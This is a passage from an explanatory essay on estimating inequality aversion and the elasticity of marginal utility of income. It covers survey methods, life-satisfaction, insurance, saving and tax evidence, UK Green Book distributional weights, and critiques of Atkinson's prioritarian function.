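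Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson-Stenman (2005), in *Are People Inequality-Averse, or Just Risk-Averse?*, had people choose between imagined societies and between lotteries on behalf of an imaginary grandchild. The median relative risk aversion, which is the curvature of a utility function inferred from choices between gambles, was between 2 and 3. Someone who is indifferent between £16,000 for certain and an even chance of £10,000 or £40,000 has a relative risk aversion of 2. The £16,000 is calculated in the same way as an equally distributed equivalent income, with probabilities in place of shares of the population.

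This figure of 2 to 3 is evidence about ρ. Carlsson and colleagues remark that economists often see it as reflecting social inequality aversion, and Hurley and colleagues list it among earlier estimates of inequality aversion. One argument for that reading starts from the economist John Harsanyi's proposal in the 1950s that an impartial judge should choose as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. Such a judge maximises average utility, so ε equals ρ and γ is zero. But accepting this argument means accepting utilitarianism, and the figure still provides no evidence about γ.

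Carlsson and colleagues also found that most people would give up some income to live in a more equal society. This is a preference about what a society is like to live in. A person might expect less crime there, or find it more pleasant, without thinking that gains to the worse off count for more. This preference is therefore not γ either, and a utilitarian could include it in people's welfare like any other preference.

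In *Inequality aversion versus risk aversion*, Kroll and Davidovitz tried to remove risk from the comparison. Their laboratory subjects chose between two risky alternatives with real prizes. Both carried the same risk for each individual, but one was more egalitarian. For example, one coin toss might determine whether two people both win £40 or both win £10, while another determines which of them wins £40 and which wins £10. Each person has an even chance of either prize under both arrangements.

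Anyone who prefers the first arrangement cares about something other than risk, but γ cannot explain the preference. A prioritarian adds up weighted utilities, and the expected total is the same in both arrangements because each person's chances are the same. The experiment isolates a concern with how people compare with each other, which neither the utilitarian nor the prioritarian formula contains. It is therefore a good test of whether inequality aversion is more than risk aversion, but not a way to estimate γ.

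### The imaginary grandchild

In *Specific egalitarianism?*, Costa-Font and Cowell (2025) used surveys in England to compare attitudes to inequality in income and in health. Their average estimates were about 0.8 for health and between 0.8 and 1.5 for income. The abstract of the working paper, Costa-Font and Cowell (2024), swaps the health and income estimates, but its tables agree with the published figures.

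About 2,000 people took part in each of the 2016 and 2017 surveys. Like the respondents of Carlsson and colleagues, they chose a society for an imaginary grandchild without knowing where in it the grandchild would end up. In society A, incomes ranged from £20,000 to £100,000, with an average of £60,000. Society B had several versions, including one with incomes from £30,000 to £70,000 and an average of £50,000. Respondents could also answer that the two were equally good. The 2017 survey added a follow-up choice to narrow each person's estimate.

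Costa-Font and Cowell took their parameter from the model of Carlsson and colleagues. It is written θ here to keep it apart from Atkinson's ε:

θ = ln(mean of A / mean of B) / ln(C of A / C of B),

where C is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of incomes divided by their mean. In the example, society A's mean is 1.2 times that of society B, and its coefficient of variation is 1.67 times as large. A respondent who finds them equally good has a θ of 0.36, and would give up about 0.36 per cent of income for a one per cent reduction in inequality.

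Atkinson's formula gives a very different number for the same answer. If incomes are spread evenly across each range, as Costa-Font and Cowell assume, a judge who is indifferent between the two societies has an ε of about 2.7. The English averages therefore can't be compared directly with the 3.27 from Ontario, because they are on different scales.

The calculation also counts any dislike of risk as inequality aversion, because it treats the grandchild's income as the society's mean. It would give a θ of 0.36 for a grandparent with a ρ of 2.7 who cares only about the grandchild's prospects and not about inequality. Costa-Font and Cowell checked whether people's willingness to take risks predicted their choices. It had no significant effect on the 2016 estimates from the grandchild question, and they conclude that risk can't be the whole explanation. But they measured willingness to take risks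 by asking people to rate themselves, so this is only weak evidence that the estimates are free of ρ.

The averages also depend heavily on the limits chosen for θ. Someone who prefers society B in the example could have any θ above 0.36. Costa-Font and Cowell limited θ to between −10 and 10 and used the midpoint of the remaining interval, so this person's score is 5.18. Someone who prefers society A scores about −4.8. When values predicted from a regression replaced these midpoints, the 2016 average fell from 1.50 to 0.55 for income and to slightly below zero for health.

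The 2016 survey also asked about the trade-off directly. Respondents rated from 1 to 10 how far they agreed that reducing inequality matters more than improving the total, or the reverse. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average scores were 0.53 for income and 0.45 for health, both close to neutral. These scores can't be converted into an ε because they don't measure how much income respondents would give up for more equality. They also partly reflect beliefs about desert, since people who attributed success entirely to effort scored 0.28 lower on the income question than those who attributed it entirely to luck.

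### Estimates for health

An estimate of aversion to health inequality may not isolate γ, even if years of healthy life seem closer to welfare than money is. An extra healthy year could be worth less to someone who already expects many. If so, the estimate combines that diminishing value with γ, just as an income estimate combines the diminishing marginal utility of income with γ.

Hurley and colleagues put the policy question to 650 other respondents, with healthy life expectancy in place of income. The mean aversion was 1.17, but almost no respondents were near it. About 49 per cent were below 1 and 48 per cent were above 3. A model that split respondents into two groups gave means of 0.3 and 7.3.

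James Tobin suggested in 1970 that people object more to some kinds of inequality than to others, and later writers expected them to object more to inequality in health than in income. Both the Ontario and the English surveys found higher average aversion to income inequality. The Ontario comparison is shaky, though, because the best-off group had 9.3 times the income of the worst-off group but only 1.2 times the healthy life expectancy. Policy B also raised mean income by 10 per cent but mean health by only 1 per cent. Abásolo and Tsuchiya, in *Comparing aversions to outcome inequality and social risk in health and income*, also varied the perspective. According to Costa-Font and Cowell, questions about outcomes and questions about social risk gave different estimates.

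Estimates of aversion to health inequality rise sharply when the people with shorter lives are also poorer. Hurley and colleagues report that two British studies describing such inequalities found medians of 10.95 and 28.9. Among their own respondents, the median was between 3.2 and 6.9 for health inequality linked to income, compared with 1.0 to 1.5 for health alone. Some people may regard a short life as unfair if poverty caused it but not if smoking did. Robson, Harlass and Brück (2026), in *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands*, treat aversion to health inequality and extra weight for people with low incomes as separate quantities. An estimate that combines the two is unsuitable as a γ for welfare in general.

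### How much may one person lose?

Fleurbaey and Zambrano propose a question in which Ana and Ben start with the same income, y. Ben's income could rise without limit, but only at Ana's expense. The judge has to say how large a loss to Ana is acceptable.

If Ana ends up with a and Ben with b, the judge breaks even when v(a) + v(b) = 2v(y). At ε = 2, v(y) is −1/y, so the condition becomes

1/a + 1/b = 2/y.

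As Ben's income grows, 1/b shrinks towards zero and 1/a approaches 2/y, so Ana's income approaches y/2 but never falls below it. If they both start on £20,000, no gain to Ben can justify leaving Ana with less than £10,000. For any ε above 1, the same steps give a protected share of her starting income of 2^(1/(1 − ε)), which is 25 per cent at ε = 1.5, 50 per cent at 2 and 71 per cent at 3.

At ε = 1 there is no floor on Ana's income. The condition is a × b = y², so she could end up with £10 if Ben received £40 million. When ε is below 1, a finite gain to Ben can justify Ana losing everything. At ε = 0.5 the judge would accept this once Ben's income reached £80,000, and at 0.25, in the middle of the leaky-bucket range, £50,400 would be enough. Fleurbaey and Zambrano find such sacrifices hard to defend and conclude that ε should be above 1. Probably few of the people who gave leaky-bucket answers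 would endorse these sacrifices either.

They acknowledge that their question pushes intuitions towards high values. It also involves only one person who gains. With two gainers, the protected share of Ana's income is 3^(1/(1 − ε)), or a third at ε = 2. If 99 other people gained without limit, her income could fall to £200 at the same ε, so a judge who chose 2 because it protects half of her income may want to reconsider. The version with two gainers also tests a judge's consistency, since no constant ε fits someone who would protect half of Ana's income in both versions.

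The answer is still a value of ε. A utilitarian who believes that ρ is 2 protects half of Ana's income without giving her any priority, because on this view utility has an upper limit, so even limitless wealth adds only a limited amount to Ben's welfare. The answer therefore depends on beliefs about how money affects welfare at incomes nobody has ever had. Fleurbaey and Zambrano note that their reasoning applies to any measure of advantage that can be compared between people, and a version of the question about welfare would give γ.

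### Classifying an estimate

Some published values were estimated without asking people any questions. *The atlas of inequality aversion* infers ε from disposable incomes in 55 countries, using an argument that relies on majority voting in democracies. Such estimates reflect everything that shapes incomes in a democracy, not only the public's moral views.

For the survey formats, the typical results and their contents are as follows.

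| Format | Typical result | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky bucket (Amiel and colleagues) | ε of 0.2 to 0.3 | ρ and γ, with dislike of waste and of taxation, and self-interest if respondents know their own position |
| Policy for a country the respondent will never live in (Hurley and colleagues) | ε of about 3 | ρ and γ, with principles such as never harming the poorest |
| Lotteries for an imaginary grandchild (Carlsson and colleagues) | 2 to 3 | Attitude to risk, which is evidence about ρ |
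| Society for an imaginary grandchild (Costa-Font and Cowell) | 0.8 to 1.5 for income, on a scale other than ε | Attitude to risk and a preference for living in an equal society |
| Agreement that equality matters more than the total (Costa-Font and Cowell) | 0.53 for income, on a scale from 0 to 1 | General attitude, including views on luck and effort |
| Equal individual risks, unequal results (Kroll and Davidovitz) | No ε | Concern with how people compare, separate from both ρ and γ |
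| Protected income (Fleurbaey and Zambrano) | ε of 2 if half is protected, about 3 if 70 per cent is | ρ and γ, with beliefs about extreme incomes |

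## Estimating how fast the marginal utility of income falls

People's answers to survey questions about fairness always depend partly on how much they think money benefits people. To measure ρ on its own, economists need evidence that doesn't involve anyone judging a distribution. They have looked at how satisfied people on different incomes say they are, how much insurance people buy, how they spread their spending over time, how they respond to a pay rise, and how governments tax them. Most of the headline estimates are between 1 and 2. That still leaves a lot of uncertainty, because an extra pound does four times as much good for someone on £10,000 as for someone on £40,000 if ρ is 1, and 16 times as much if ρ is 2.

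### Life satisfaction and income

The most direct method compares people's incomes with how happy or satisfied they say they are. Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, used six surveys from more than 50 countries, with about 212,000 observations from between 1972 and 2005. They kept people aged 30 to 55, whose current income is a good guide to their usual income, and converted all the answers to a scale from 0 to 10. Then they fitted the equation

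h = b × (y^(1 − ρ) − 1) / (1 − ρ) + other influences + error,

where h is the person's answer and y is household income. The other influences include age, sex, education, marital status and employment. The coefficient b measures how much money matters, and ρ measures how quickly it stops mattering.

The simplest case to work by hand is h = a + b ln y, where satisfaction h rises by a constant b for each unit of log income. An extra pound then adds b/y points. If income y rises by one per cent, b/y falls by one per cent, so ρ is 1 whatever b is. In the American survey, b was about 0.7. Doubling someone's income therefore adds 0.7 × ln 2, or about half a point, whether it goes from £10,000 to £20,000 or from £40,000 to £80,000. The second doubling takes four times as much money, so each pound adds a quarter as much satisfaction.

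The curve in the real data bends slightly more than this. The best-fitting ρ was between 1.19 and 1.34 in each of the six surveys, and 1.26 for the surveys combined, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.16 to 1.37. At 1.26, an extra pound does 5.7 times as much good for the person on £10,000 as for the person on £40,000. Estimates for separate groups ran from 1.13 for people with little education to 1.44 for people who had never married, and all were statistically compatible with 1.26. Following the same Germans and Britons from year to year gave a smaller b but a similar curve, so fixed differences in personality probably don't explain the result.

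The method assumes that reported satisfaction measures utility on an evenly spaced scale, and that rich and poor people use the scale the same way. In its defence, Layard and colleagues point out that people's answers agree with ratings by friends and strangers, and with activity in brain areas that register good and bad feelings. This is good evidence that the answers reflect something real, but it can't show that the step from 8 to 9 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. Hammitt adds that it's not always clear whether respondents are describing their present wellbeing or their whole lives.

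### If people compress the top of the scale

If moving from 8 to 9 on the scale takes a bigger real improvement than moving from 3 to 4, some of the flattening at high incomes would come from how people use the scale, and the true ρ would be lower than the estimate. An experiment that Layard and colleagues describe gives some reason to suspect this. When people rated the length of noises from 1 to 7, they placed the longer ones too close together, but when the scale had no upper limit, their ratings were roughly proportional to the true lengths.

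The size of the shift is easy to calculate in the logarithmic case. If each step on the scale represents r times as much welfare as the step below it, then

ρ = 1 − b ln r.

When income rises by one per cent, an extra pound buys one per cent less satisfaction. This fall is partly offset because the person is now slightly higher on the scale, where each point represents b ln r per cent more welfare. With b at 0.7, ρ is 0.72 if each step is worth 1.5 times the one below, and 0.51 if it is worth twice as much. For ρ to be zero, each step would have to be worth more than four times the one below, and the step from 9 to 10 would represent over 380,000 times as much welfare as the step from 0 to 1. The estimate is fairly robust because income moves people so little along the scale that it must quadruple to raise satisfaction by one point.

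To estimate the compression, Layard and colleagues looked at unexplained year-to-year changes in individual Germans' answers. These changes were about 15 per cent smaller for each additional point of satisfaction. If the underlying changes in welfare were the same size for everyone, each point near the top of the scale must represent more welfare than a point lower down. They calculated that correcting for this would lower ρ by only 0.02, to 1.24.

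That correction looks too small. It should equal the measured rate of compression, 0.153, multiplied by b, the effect of log income on satisfaction. Their calculation leaves out b, so the result changes if income is measured in cents instead of euros. Their reported slope of 0.55 for the German survey gives a correction of about 0.08, close to the 0.09 they obtained from the same data with another test. This would put ρ at about 1.18, still above 1, the value for logarithmic utility.

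The answer scale may have no compression to correct. Layard and Oparina cite research in which people answered the same question twice, and the differences between their two answers were about equally large at every point on the scale. People also gave similar answers on a continuous scale and on a numbered one. But equally large differences imply that the points on the scale are equally spaced in welfare only if the smallest change people notice is always the same amount of welfare. The surveys show how income relates to answers, but separating the effect of income on welfare from the effect of welfare on answers always requires an assumption.

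### Insurance and gambles

Economists have more often inferred ρ from people's choices. In the standard theory, people facing a risk choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The faster their marginal utility of income falls, the more they will pay to avoid a gamble.

Insurance provides data on this. Let λ be the loading, the proportion by which premiums exceed expected claims. Someone who maximises expected utility will insure approximately this share of their wealth:

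share insured = 1 − λ/ρ.

With a loading of 30 per cent, a person whose ρ is 1 insures 70 per cent of their wealth, and a person whose ρ is 2 insures 85 per cent. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review for HM Treasury, reports that Ben Groom and David Maddison applied this method to British data in 2019 and estimated ρ at 2.19. People's insurance choices also depend on how well they understand the contract, whether they can afford the premium and whether they trust the insurer to pay.

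Estimates from risky choices vary enormously. Layard and colleagues mention a study of game-show contestants who were nearly indifferent to risk, a study of insurance buyers that implied a figure above 10, and calculations in which only a figure of 30 or more can explain why shares have returned so much more than safe assets. At 30, a person would swap an even chance of £10,000 or £40,000 for a certain £10,250. It is hard to believe that money loses its value that quickly for anyone. Kaplow, who treats risk aversion as the measure of utility curvature, reports that many economists favour a figure between 1 and 2.

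### Saving

A person who saves a pound gives up its value today for the value of a pound plus interest later. They are saving the right amount when the two are equal. If utility is isoelastic, this implies approximately

growth in consumption = (r − δ) / ρ,

where r is the real interest rate and δ is the rate at which the person discounts future utility. When ρ is high, people want steady spending and hardly adjust it when interest rates change. Groom and Maddison estimated a ρ of about 1.6 from British consumption and interest rates. At that value, a rise of one percentage point in the interest rate speeds up consumption growth by about 0.6 points.

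This method assumes that people can borrow and save freely, and that the utility of this year's spending doesn't depend on last year's. Habits violate the second assumption. Someone used to an expensive life may try very hard to avoid cutting back, even if it never made them much better off.

### Work and safety

How people respond to pay rises is also evidence. A higher wage means that each hour of work earns more, but it also makes the worker richer, so each pound is worth less to them. For someone who lives entirely on their earnings, the utility of an hour's pay at unchanged hours is proportional to w^(1 − ρ), where w is the hourly wage. A pay rise therefore makes people work more if ρ is below 1 and less if it is above 1, and leaves their hours unchanged if it is exactly 1. If ρ were very high, people would cut their hours sharply when their pay rose. In 2006 the economist Raj Chetty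 used estimates of how labour supply responds to pay and income to put an upper limit on ρ. The simple version of this argument assumes that people can choose their hours and that working more does not change what spending is worth to them, which commuting and childcare costs make doubtful.

Another approach uses what people will pay for safety. Hammitt describes studies which assume that a small increase in the chance of survival benefits everyone equally. If a richer person will pay more for it, a pound must be worth less to them, and ρ equals the percentage by which willingness to pay rises when income rises by one per cent. Pooled estimates of that percentage are about 0.6, far below most other estimates of ρ.

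Dropping the assumption makes the conflict worse. In a simple expected-utility model where death has zero utility, the amount a person will pay per unit of risk reduction is proportional to u(y)/u′(y). A one per cent rise in income increases this amount by k + ρ per cent, so if the total is 0.6, ρ must be below 0.6. Some economists reject the comparison because they think people's feelings about death are too complicated for the model. That objection is reasonable, but people's feelings about money and risk may also be too complicated for the insurance model.

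### Tax schedules

The last method treats the tax system as a statement about utility. It assumes that governments set income tax so that everybody gives up the same amount of utility, whatever their income. With isoelastic utility, this gives

ρ = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) / ln(1 − average tax rate).

If someone pays 28 per cent of their income in tax and 40 per cent on their next pound, ρ is ln 0.60 / ln 0.72, or about 1.55. A flat tax, where the two rates are equal, gives a ρ of 1. Groom and Maddison estimated 1.515 from the recent British tax schedule and about 1.57 from schedules between 1949 and 2010.

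Freeman and Groom consider this relatively direct evidence for their purposes, because they want to estimate the value society places on an extra pound. But it is among the weakest evidence for isolating ρ. Equal sacrifice is a non-utilitarian principle of fairness, since a utilitarian wants the smallest total sacrifice. Tax schedules can also be read as governments' attempts to maximise social welfare. Hammitt makes a related point about this reading, which is that if the social welfare function is prioritarian, the schedule reveals the combined effect of ρ and γ. Actual taxes also reflect lobbying, the need for revenue and worries about discouraging work.

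### Pooling the estimates

Groom and Maddison combined their British estimates of the elasticity of marginal utility with one based on life satisfaction and obtained 1.53, with a confidence interval of 1.44 to 1.61. The estimates from the different methods did not differ by more than chance could explain.

The most recent meta-analysis, which is much larger, pooled 1,711 estimates from 158 American and British studies, giving more weight to precise ones. It found a mean of 1.61, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.18 to 2.05. Removing the highest and lowest tenth of the estimates barely changed the mean.

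The confidence interval makes the evidence look more consistent than it is. The great majority of the studies inferred ρ from saving, and 14 per cent of the saving estimates were negative, which would mean that extra money becomes more valuable to people as they get richer. Another 26 per cent were above 5. The average of such scattered estimates can have a narrow confidence interval and still be wrong, especially if the studies share a mistaken assumption.

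The mean was 1.7 for saving studies and 1.2 for studies of consumer demand, which infer ρ from how purchases of a good such as food change with incomes and prices. It was 1.9 for older studies and 1.1 for those since 2000. None of these differences was statistically significant once the researchers controlled for the others. A range of 1 to 2 for ρ is reasonable, but the satisfaction surveys and the newer studies both suggest that the lower half is more likely.

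### Do gambles measure welfare?

Suppose someone is indifferent between £20,000 for certain and an even chance of £10,000 or £40,000. Different values of ρ could explain this choice. The person could get equal benefit from every pound, so that ρ is 0, but dislike taking risks with their welfare. Or their ρ could be 2 and they could enjoy such risks. The usual interpretation is that their utility is the logarithm of income, so ρ is 1, but Hammitt calls this kind of inference "logically flawed".

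These three people could make identical choices in every gamble over money, just as the utilitarian and the prioritarian with the same ε agreed about every transfer. The mathematics is the same, except that an attitude to risk replaces a moral priority. More realistic theories of risky choice don't solve the problem, because even if they predict better which gambles people will accept, a ranking of gambles doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another.

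The philosophers John Broome and Matthew Adler defend the usual interpretation by adding the Bernoulli axiom, which holds that people are neutral towards risks to their own welfare. This means they are indifferent between a gamble and a certain outcome with the same expected welfare. Given this axiom, only the logarithmic interpretation fits the example. Broome makes the axiom part of the definition of a quantity of welfare. Adler uses it to argue that gambles and direct judgements about differences in welfare must give the same measure.

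The axiom has an awkward consequence when people differ in their attitudes to risk. To compare the welfare of a cautious person and a bold one with the same income, an analyst has to decide where their utility functions meet. If the analyst assumes that they are equally well off at one low income and one high income, the cautious person counts as better off at every income in between. If the analyst assumes that they have the same welfare and the same marginal utility at the poverty line, the cautious person counts as worse off at every other income. Either way, their attitudes to risk affect who has the stronger claim to help even when the policy involves no risk, which Hammitt finds perverse.

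Estimates from saving face the same objection, because people may simply prefer smooth spending. Life-satisfaction estimates avoid this objection, and Layard and colleagues also prefer them because people are often wrong about how much they will enjoy things. Hammitt accepts none of the methods as objective, and concludes that evidence can inform a judgement about ρ but never confirm it.

The satisfaction estimates seem the best starting point for separating ρ from γ, particularly if life satisfaction is also the measure of welfare that γ will apply to. If a risk-based estimate also reflects a dislike of risk itself, it overstates ρ, and subtracting it from ε will understate γ.

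### Weights in official guidance

Governments use ρ mainly in setting discount rates, because an extra pound will do less for people in the future if they are richer by then. Some official guidance also uses it to weight benefits to people on different incomes. The UK's Green Book, the Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, gives a group with typical income m this weight:

weight = (national median income / m)^ρ.

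A £100 benefit to a household on half the median income counts as £200 if ρ is 1, but as more than £300 if ρ equals the meta-analysis's mean. The table gives the weights for several values of ρ.

| ρ | Source of the value | Weight at half the median income | Weight at twice the median income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Discounting guidance from HM Treasury | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 1.25 | Recommendation by Freeman and Groom | 2.38 | 0.42 |
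| 1.3 | Rounded estimate from Layard and colleagues | 2.46 | 0.41 |
| 1.61 | Pooled American and British studies | 3.05 | 0.33 |

The 2018 edition of the Green Book based these weights on the life-satisfaction estimate alone, although the Treasury used 1 for discounting future benefits. In June 2026, Freeman and Groom recommended 1.25 for both purposes, which the Treasury is free to reject. They describe the common value as a simplifying convention, since comparing people and comparing dates are different problems.

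The Treasury's February 2026 edition of the Green Book encourages officials more strongly to use distributional weights where relevant, according to Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger*. But Batley (2026), in *Distribution Incidence Research*, a report for the UK Department for Transport, found that governments hardly ever use them in official work, and never in transport. Few British transport models separate travellers by income. It is also hard to tell who ends up with the benefits. For example, a faster train may raise rents near the station, so that landlords receive the gains that appeared to go to passengers.

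Extreme incomes cause another difficulty. With a ρ of 1.61 and American incomes, a household on $5,000 gets a weight of about 82, so a small benefit to a few very poor households can determine the result of an analysis. Applied work by the meta-analysis team limits weights to between 0.5 and 5.

In the United States, the 2023 version of Circular A-4, the federal guidance on analysing regulations, allowed agencies to use distributional weights. The government revoked it in 2025 and restored the 2003 version, which does not endorse these weights. The research organisation Equitable Growth argued in a 2025 report that many federal agencies and nonprofit organisations could still apply weights, using the same isoelastic formula.

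All these weights follow from a utilitarian sum and contain no γ, so a prioritarian would multiply each one again by the extra priority due to a person at that level of welfare. In *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs*, Acland and Greenberg call the utilitarian weights utility-weights. They regard applying these weights as a proper task for analysts, since it corrects a biased measure of welfare, but would leave any further priority for the poor to elected decision-makers.

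The formula excludes γ, but the number officials put into it may partly reflect γ. Freeman and Groom gave the most weight to social choices such as tax schedules, together with life satisfaction and expert judgement. One survey respondent wanted to keep the value at 1 but call it inequality aversion. To the extent that such views influenced the choice of 1.25, the official figure is partly an ε, and an analyst who uses it as a pure ρ will mistake some of the public's moral priorities for the effect of money on people's lives.

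## Subtracting utility curvature from an income estimate

An analyst with an ε from a survey, a ρ from another source and a value for k can rearrange ε = ρ + kγ to get

γ = (ε − ρ) / k.

Suppose ε is 1.5 and ρ is 1.3, so the difference is 0.2. Then γ is 2 if k is 0.1, and 0.5 if k is 0.4. The clinic's two patients have welfare levels of 10 and 40. A unit of welfare counts 16 times as much for the worse-off patient if γ is 2, and twice as much if γ is 0.5.

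Small changes in ρ also have large effects. The table keeps ε at 1.5.

| ρ | γ if k is 0.1 | γ if k is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 1.2 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 1.3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1.4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.6 | −1 | −0.25 |

Every ρ in the table is within the range the evidence supports. Yet when k is 0.1, the patient at 10 gets about 1,000 times as much weight as the patient at 40 in the top row, and a quarter as much in the bottom row.

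### Why small errors become large ones

Dividing by k multiplies any error in ε or ρ by 1/k, which is ten when k is 0.1. To know γ to within 0.5, an analyst would have to know the difference between ε and ρ to within 0.05. The confidence interval for ρ from the life-satisfaction surveys is fairly narrow, 1.16 to 1.37, but even if ε were exactly 1.5, it would put γ anywhere from 1.3 to 3.4. The interval from the meta-analysis, 1.18 to 2.05, would put γ anywhere from −5.5 to 3.2.

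If the errors in ε and ρ are independent, the standard error of γ is √(σ_ε² + σ_ρ²) / k, where σ_ε and σ_ρ are the standard errors of the two estimates. If both are 0.1, which would be very precise for this field, and k is 0.1, the standard error of γ is 1.4. This figure does not include any error in k.

An error in k changes the size of γ but not its sign, as long as k is positive. Doubling k, for example, halves γ. The sign is therefore the most reliable result that subtraction offers. An analyst who knows nothing about k except that it is positive can still tell whether a judge gives priority to the worse off (ε above ρ) or to the better off (ε below ρ).

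The errors grow because judgements about income contain little information about γ when k is small. Suppose two judges both believe that ρ is 1.3 and are considering a small transfer from someone on £40,000 to someone on £10,000. If one is a utilitarian, she would accept losing up to 84 per cent of the transfer. If the other has an ε of 1.5, and therefore a γ of 2 when k is 0.1, he would accept losing up to 87.5 per cent. Survey respondents who answer in round numbers are unlikely to reveal which judge they resemble.

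The two estimates also usually describe different things. A respondent's ε depends on how much good the respondent thinks money does, whereas the studies of satisfaction, insurance and saving try to find out how much good it actually does. If respondents believe that ρ is 0.8 and it is really 1.3, subtracting 1.3 instead of 0.8 lowers the estimate of γ by 5 when k is 0.1, even though the respondents' moral views are the same in both cases. Surveys could reduce this problem by also asking respondents how much good they think money does.

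### Where welfare is zero

As Kaplow's example of two incomes showed, k depends on where utility is zero, and with logarithmic utility the unit of income decides that. If welfare is zero at an income of y₀, then

k = 1 / ln(y/y₀).

For other values of ρ, k is (1 − ρ) / (1 − (y/y₀)^(ρ − 1)). *Prioritarianism and Climate Change* (Adler and Treich, 2015) uses this expression in a formula for discount rates. Setting ε to 1.5 and ρ to 1.3 gives these results.

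| Income at which welfare is zero | k at £40,000 | γ at £40,000 | k at £10,000 | γ at £10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £390 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.18 | 1.1 |
| £1,000 | 0.15 | 1.3 | 0.30 | 0.7 |
| £6,200 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 1.95 | 0.1 |

For someone on £40,000, welfare therefore reaches zero at £390 a year if k is 0.1 and at £6,200 if k is 0.4. The table also shows that γ varies with income even when ε and ρ are constant, so anyone who reports a γ from subtraction needs to state the income it applies to.

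It is unclear whether locating the zero is a factual question or a moral one. Kaplow treats it as factual and suggests that utility might be zero at subsistence, or at the income below which life would be too miserable to be worth living. Adler and Treich call the choice of zero a critical normative question for anyone who applies Atkinson's function to welfare. For any positive γ, the weight this function gives to a small gain for one person, relative to the same gain for anyone better off, grows without limit as that person's welfare approaches zero, so the choice of zero determines who gets absolute priority.

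They suggest setting the zero of welfare at or below the lowest consumption on which a person can survive, so that nobody's welfare is negative, but they accept that others may disagree. A very low zero makes the ratios between ordinary people's welfare levels close to 1, so γ has little effect on their relative priority. Both views seem partly right. It may be a fact that a certain life is not worth living, but it doesn't follow that people just above that point should have almost infinite priority.

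### Two ways to measure k

Life-satisfaction surveys offer one way. If satisfaction is h = a + b ln y, a one per cent rise in income adds b/100 points, so as a percentage of the person's current satisfaction

k = b / h.

In the American survey that Layard and colleagues used, b was about 0.7. For someone who reports a satisfaction of 7, k is then 0.1, and for someone who reports 4, it is about 0.18. Since ρ is 1 in this model, an ε of 1.5 implies a γ of 5 for the person who reports 7.

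This calculation assumes that a satisfaction of 0 means zero welfare. If life is worth living only above some higher point z, then k is b / (h − z). For the person at 7, moving z from 0 to 2 raises k to 0.14 and lowers γ to 3.6. Moving it to 5 raises k to 0.35 and lowers γ to 1.4. Satisfaction surveys can measure b, but estimating γ also requires a value for z.

Kaplow proposes a method that finds the zero from behaviour. People accept and avoid risks of death all the time, and what they will pay for safety shows how much they value being alive compared with having more money. Suppose a person on income y expects N more years like this one, gets no utility from being dead, and will pay at most m this year to reduce the risk of dying by q. The utility of the money must equal the expected utility of the years it saves, so m × u′(y) = q × N × u(y), and therefore

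k = qNy / m.

k is 0.4 if someone on £40,000 with 40 years to live would pay £400 to avoid a risk of 1 in 10,000, and 0.1 if they would pay £1,600.

This puts the zero at a life no better than being dead, where many people would expect it. But the model leaves out dependants, the fear of dying and interest rates. It also fits badly with the other half of the subtraction, because combining it with the pooled studies of safety gives a ρ below 0.6 rather than 1.3.

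### The case for Atkinson's function over welfare

Reporting a single γ implies that Atkinson's power function is the right one for welfare. That function requires welfare to be non-negative and measured on a ratio scale, so that it makes sense to say one person is four times as well off as another.

The legal scholar Matthew Adler, one of the main defenders of prioritarianism, accepts these requirements because he thinks the ranking of policies should not depend on the units in which welfare is measured. Multiplying every welfare number by three leaves all comparisons of levels, differences and ratios unchanged. If a function then ranked two policies differently, its ranking would depend on something other than these comparisons, and Adler and Treich find it hard to see what that could be. Atkinson's functions are the only prioritarian ones whose rankings stay the same under every such rescaling.

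In *Utils and Shmutils*, a review of Adler's book *Measuring Social Welfare*, Nebel (2021) objects that some lives really are worse than nothing, such as those containing only suffering. Atkinson's function then fails as it did for negative utilities. At some values of γ, one such life leaves the total for the whole population undefined, so the function can't compare any policies. At others, it ranks a policy higher for making these people's lives even worse, or for taking welfare from the worst off among them and giving it to the less badly off.

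Restricting the function to populations in which every life is worth living would not solve the problem. Policymakers can never be certain that a population meets this condition, and even a small chance of a life not worth living causes the same problem when they calculate expected social welfare.

Setting the zero at the worst possible life would rule out negative numbers, but Nebel doubts that there is a worst possible life, since more suffering always seems possible. This choice would also give strange results when policies affect how many people exist. If γ is below 1, every extra life adds to the total, so a large enough number of people living barely above the worst possible level would be better than any number of excellent lives. If γ is above 1, every extra life subtracts from the total, so enough wonderful lives would be worse than any number of horrible ones.

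### Moving the zero reverses a choice

An analyst might instead set the zero separately for each decision, at the lowest welfare anyone could end up with. Nebel uses an example to show the problem with this approach. Ann and Bob are equally miserable, and a policymaker can either raise the welfare of both by 1 unit or raise Bob's alone by 3. With the zero at their present level, the options are (1, 1) and (0, 3). If γ is 0.5, each person adds twice the square root of their welfare to the total. The totals are 4 and 3.46, so the policymaker should help both.

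Now there is a third option, which would make both of them 100 units worse off. Nobody wants it, but it is the lowest level, so it becomes the new zero. The original options become (101, 101) and (100, 103), with totals of 40.20 and 40.30, so the policymaker should help only Bob. Anyone who wanted that result could get it by proposing a bad enough option. The two original options tie when the zero moves down by only an eighth of a unit, and any larger shift reverses the choice.

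Atkinson's function responds to ratios. When Ann is at 0 and Bob is at 3, she is infinitely far behind him in proportional terms. At 100 and 103, they are almost equal, so the function is nearly utilitarian and ranks the larger total gain higher.

Nebel also shows that the difficulty extends beyond Atkinson's function, because no prioritarian rule can handle both positive and negative welfare and also pass Adler's rescaling test. Suppose four people are at zero, and that raising one by 1 unit while lowering another by w leaves things exactly as good as before. Making the same change to the other two people must also leave things as good as before, so the outcome where two people gain 1 and two lose w is exactly as good as the starting point. By the rescaling test, so is the outcome where one person gains 2 and another loses 2w. But a prioritarian would prefer the first outcome, because it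 spreads both the gain and the loss over two people. The first outcome would then have to be both better than the starting point and exactly as good.

### Welfare with units

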